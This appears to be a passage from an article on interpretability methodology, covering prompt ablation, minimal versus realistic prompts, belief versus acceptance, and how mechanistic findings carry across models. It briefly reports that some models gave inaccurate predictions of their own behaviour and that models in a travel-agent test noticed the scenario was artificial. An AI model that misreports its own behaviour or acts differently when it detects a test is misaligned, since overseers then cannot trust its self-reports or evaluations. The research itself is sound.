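| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The percentages for the numbers and the request for hours don't measure how much either part contributed to solving the original puzzle. Without the numbers there was nothing to calculate, and the model guessed a small, plausible number of hours that happened to match the right answer, so the numbers appear hardly to matter. Without the request for hours, it usually answered in minutes, so the request appears to matter most, even though 60 minutes is the same length of time as 1 hour.

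Replacing part of a prompt often works better than deleting it, because the task stays the same and a researcher can predict the answer. If the puzzle had 720 pieces, for example, a model that used the numbers would answer 2. The last stage of the discount series has the same weakness as the puzzle test.

Five replies are also too few to show that a part has no effect. By the formula for held-out templates, even if all five answers are unchanged, the true rate of change could be as high as 45%, so the test could miss a part that affects almost half of answers.

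Editing the prompt and rerunning it is a more reliable way to find out which part mattered than asking the model, although training can improve models' predictions of how they would respond to an edit. When asked, Opus 4.7 chose the instruction to give a smaller number, the only part whose removal changed nothing. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a note in an arithmetic problem gave a person's weight as one pound less than the calculation did. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to fit the note in 9 of 10 replies and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, yet both predicted that they would ignore it.

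### The argument for realistic contexts

Some researchers look inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. They might train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, for example, and take its success as evidence that the model has something like beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that claims of this kind need behavioural tests across realistic contexts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

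1. Evidence for a belief has to rule out similar states, such as acceptance. To accept something is to act on it as if it were true, with or without believing it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial, for example.
2. These states differ in how they vary with context. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.
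3. Probes and similar methods test a signal under conditions too narrow to reveal that variation.
4. Claims about such states therefore need tests of how the whole model behaves when the context changes.

They suggest varying a language model's training, standing instructions, prompt, tools and earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A severe test of whether a model believes that a bridge is safe might make a mistake more harmful while leaving the evidence unchanged. If the model then stopped treating the bridge as safe, "acceptance" would describe its attitude better than "belief".

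They support the argument with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects with an electric field, and when two fish meet, they change their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce signals that reach a small part of the body until they observed fish catching prey. When they applied such signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. Asking a model for a number could likewise miss parts of the model that are active only when an answer has consequences.

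A defender of minimal prompts could accept the first two steps and reject the third, because minimal prompts can vary the context too. A contrast pair can change only how serious a mistake would be, whereas a realistic scenario with higher stakes usually also brings in new facts, a different tone and other people's interests. The purple-grass prompts similarly isolated the reliability of a claim. A set of such pairs could distinguish belief from acceptance better than a few elaborate scenarios.

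The conclusion also doesn't apply to every claim about a model's internals. Someone who says that zeroing a neuron makes 17 more likely for the range 1 to 40 isn't attributing a belief to the model. Testing that claim requires new wordings of the request, but not a conversation about bridges. The argument becomes relevant when the researcher gives the neuron a broader label, such as "preference for familiar numbers".

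Realistic tests don't solve the problem of generalising either. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. Behaviour can also be ambiguous. For example, interpreting correct answers to the car-wash question required contrast pairs.

Their argument is convincing for broad psychological labels but much weaker for narrow claims about mechanisms. It supports testing a wide range of contexts before using a word like "belief", but it is not a reason to prefer long prompts to short ones at each step of that testing.

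### The case for minimal prompts

The main advantage of a minimal prompt is that fewer causes can explain the answer. A researcher can check every word of "Give me a number between 1 and 30" in a few seconds. In a long conversation, changing only one thing at a time is hard, even for an agent designed to do it. About a tenth of the edits that reached CHIVE's last filter changed several things at once, sometimes by accident.

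Measurement is more sensitive when the possible answers can be listed. CHIVE has to reduce each reply to yes or no, and it ignores behaviour that occurs less than 30% of the time. When the valid answers are thirty numbers, a researcher can detect shifts too small to change the answer, as Huang and Liu did with 17 and 15, without collecting any replies.

Holtzman and Tan (2025) add in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model and change a single detail, which is rarely possible with people. Models in the travel-agent test detected signs that the scenario was artificial, so the paper's further suggestion that models are free of observer effects is too optimistic. Exact repetition is also possible with ordinary prompts, so it is a better argument for experimenting on models than for using minimal prompts. Short prompts help here mostly because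 each repetition takes less computation.

A narrow prompt can also produce a hypothesis precise enough to refute. Holtzman and Tan distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for wording that works, from prompt science, which makes claims that further prompts could refute. Their examples include tests of a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In closer tests, an early version of GPT-4 that had seemed to show many new abilities could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, than with others. One prompt with a shift of 8 is enough to refute the claim that the model can apply any shift, whereas the claim that it "understands ciphers" is too vague to refute that way.

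Holtzman and Tan defend prompting in general, so their argument supports CHIVE as much as the number request. They see prompting as a way to discover regularities, which researchers can then explain by studying the model's internals. They also consider sensitivity to wording useful because it reveals what influences the model. This is a good answer to the complaint that minimal prompts are fragile, as long as researchers report the fragility instead of choosing the wording that gives the neatest result.

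Researchers have also argued informally about whether narrow prompts are worth using on large models. One objection is that a large model packs many circuits into the same neurons. A narrow set of prompts activates only some of them, so an explanation that seems complete may fail when broader text activates the rest. Sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the drink are also rare in ordinary text, so learning that exact task well would do little to improve the model's predictions during training.

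Some researchers would therefore rather train a small model on the narrow task and study that. They can then examine it on everything it was trained to do, and it is obvious that the findings may not apply to larger models. Li and Webb's models of entities and attributes are examples. But a small model trained on number requests would learn whatever preferences its training examples contained, so it couldn't explain why Qwen3-4B chooses 17. To explain a quirk of a particular model, researchers have to study that model, probably on broader text as well.

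### Extending a result to new prompts and models

Before extending a result, a researcher has to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism again. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways parts of two models can correspond. The parts can perform the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar patterns of weights.

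Trott tested two of these with attention heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting weights. In nearly all of these models, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only what the heads attended to, and didn't test whether they affected the models' predictions.

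Researchers therefore can't carry over a claim about a numbered part, such as neuron 8172 in layer 29, to another model. They have to look for a part that does the same job, and may not find one, as happened with Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Trott thinks doing the same job is probably the only strictly necessary correspondence. The other correspondences can strengthen the case, for instance if the neurons also influence the answer through the same kinds of later parts.

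Extending a result to new prompts in the same model is a different problem, because the weights, positions and training history stay the same. Which parts are active, what they do and how they interact can still change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers principles that help here, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience.

Measurement comes first, since disturbing the prompt or scoring the answer differently can lead to a different mechanism. A result should hold under a reasonable change of method on the original prompts before anyone tries it on new ones. Researchers should also treat the choice of a neuron, head or circuit as a hypothesis, because in the number experiments one neuron could change the answer but carried almost none of the natural difference between instructions.

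Hu and colleagues separate three questions that researchers often merge: whether the model uses the information in a part, what the part does with it, and how the part depends on others. Damaging a part can't answer all three. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, singing later recovers. The initial disruption occurs partly because the sudden change disturbs other regions. Language models can also compensate for a removed attention head, and how much they compensate varies with the prompt. A head could therefore seem important on one prompt and unimportant on another while doing the same job in both.

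To identify what a part does, a researcher should predict what an intervention will change, where it will change it, and what it will leave the same. The test of GPT-2's heads on true statements worked this way, because it distinguished suppressing falsehoods from suppressing all copying. Researchers can test such predictions on prompts about any subject, so the predictions are more useful for generalising than a score from the original prompts.

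Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays constant across conditions, which may be more abstract than the part the researcher started with. Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same algorithm. In that case, the claim about the algorithm would transfer, but the list of edges would apply only to the prompts used to find it.

### A checklist for published claims

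The questions below apply to claims that part of a model explains a behaviour. A claim limited to the prompts and models tested can be sound without satisfying the last three.

| Question | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Does the model still give valid answers to the stripped prompt? | The thirty numbers form a tidy distribution, but the model almost never begins its reply with one. |
| Did the edit leave the task and the unit unchanged? | An answer changes from 1 hour to 60 minutes and counts as a different answer. |
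| Do irrelevant edits, such as a blank line, have much less effect than the edit under study? | The layout decides between two flights, and the researcher credits the price. |
| Does the effect appear when the researcher uses values from real prompts? | An oversized edit controls the answer through a part that normally contributes little. |
| Do matched random parts or directions have a much smaller effect? | Any damage to the same layers would have lowered the score. |
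| Does the description correctly predict what should stay the same? | Heads that suppress all copying look like heads that support facts. |
| Does a tool's explanation predict new edits better than reading the conversation does? | The tool repeats what is already visible in the prompt. |
| Did the researcher test whole new templates and at least one other subject? | A direction that works for the colour of grass fails for what objects are made of. |
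| Did the researcher repeat the test on ordinary prompts? | The part matters when a model picks a number but not when it sets a discount. |
| For a claim about other models, did the researcher search each one for a part that does the same job? | A layer and neuron number from one model points to something unrelated in another. |
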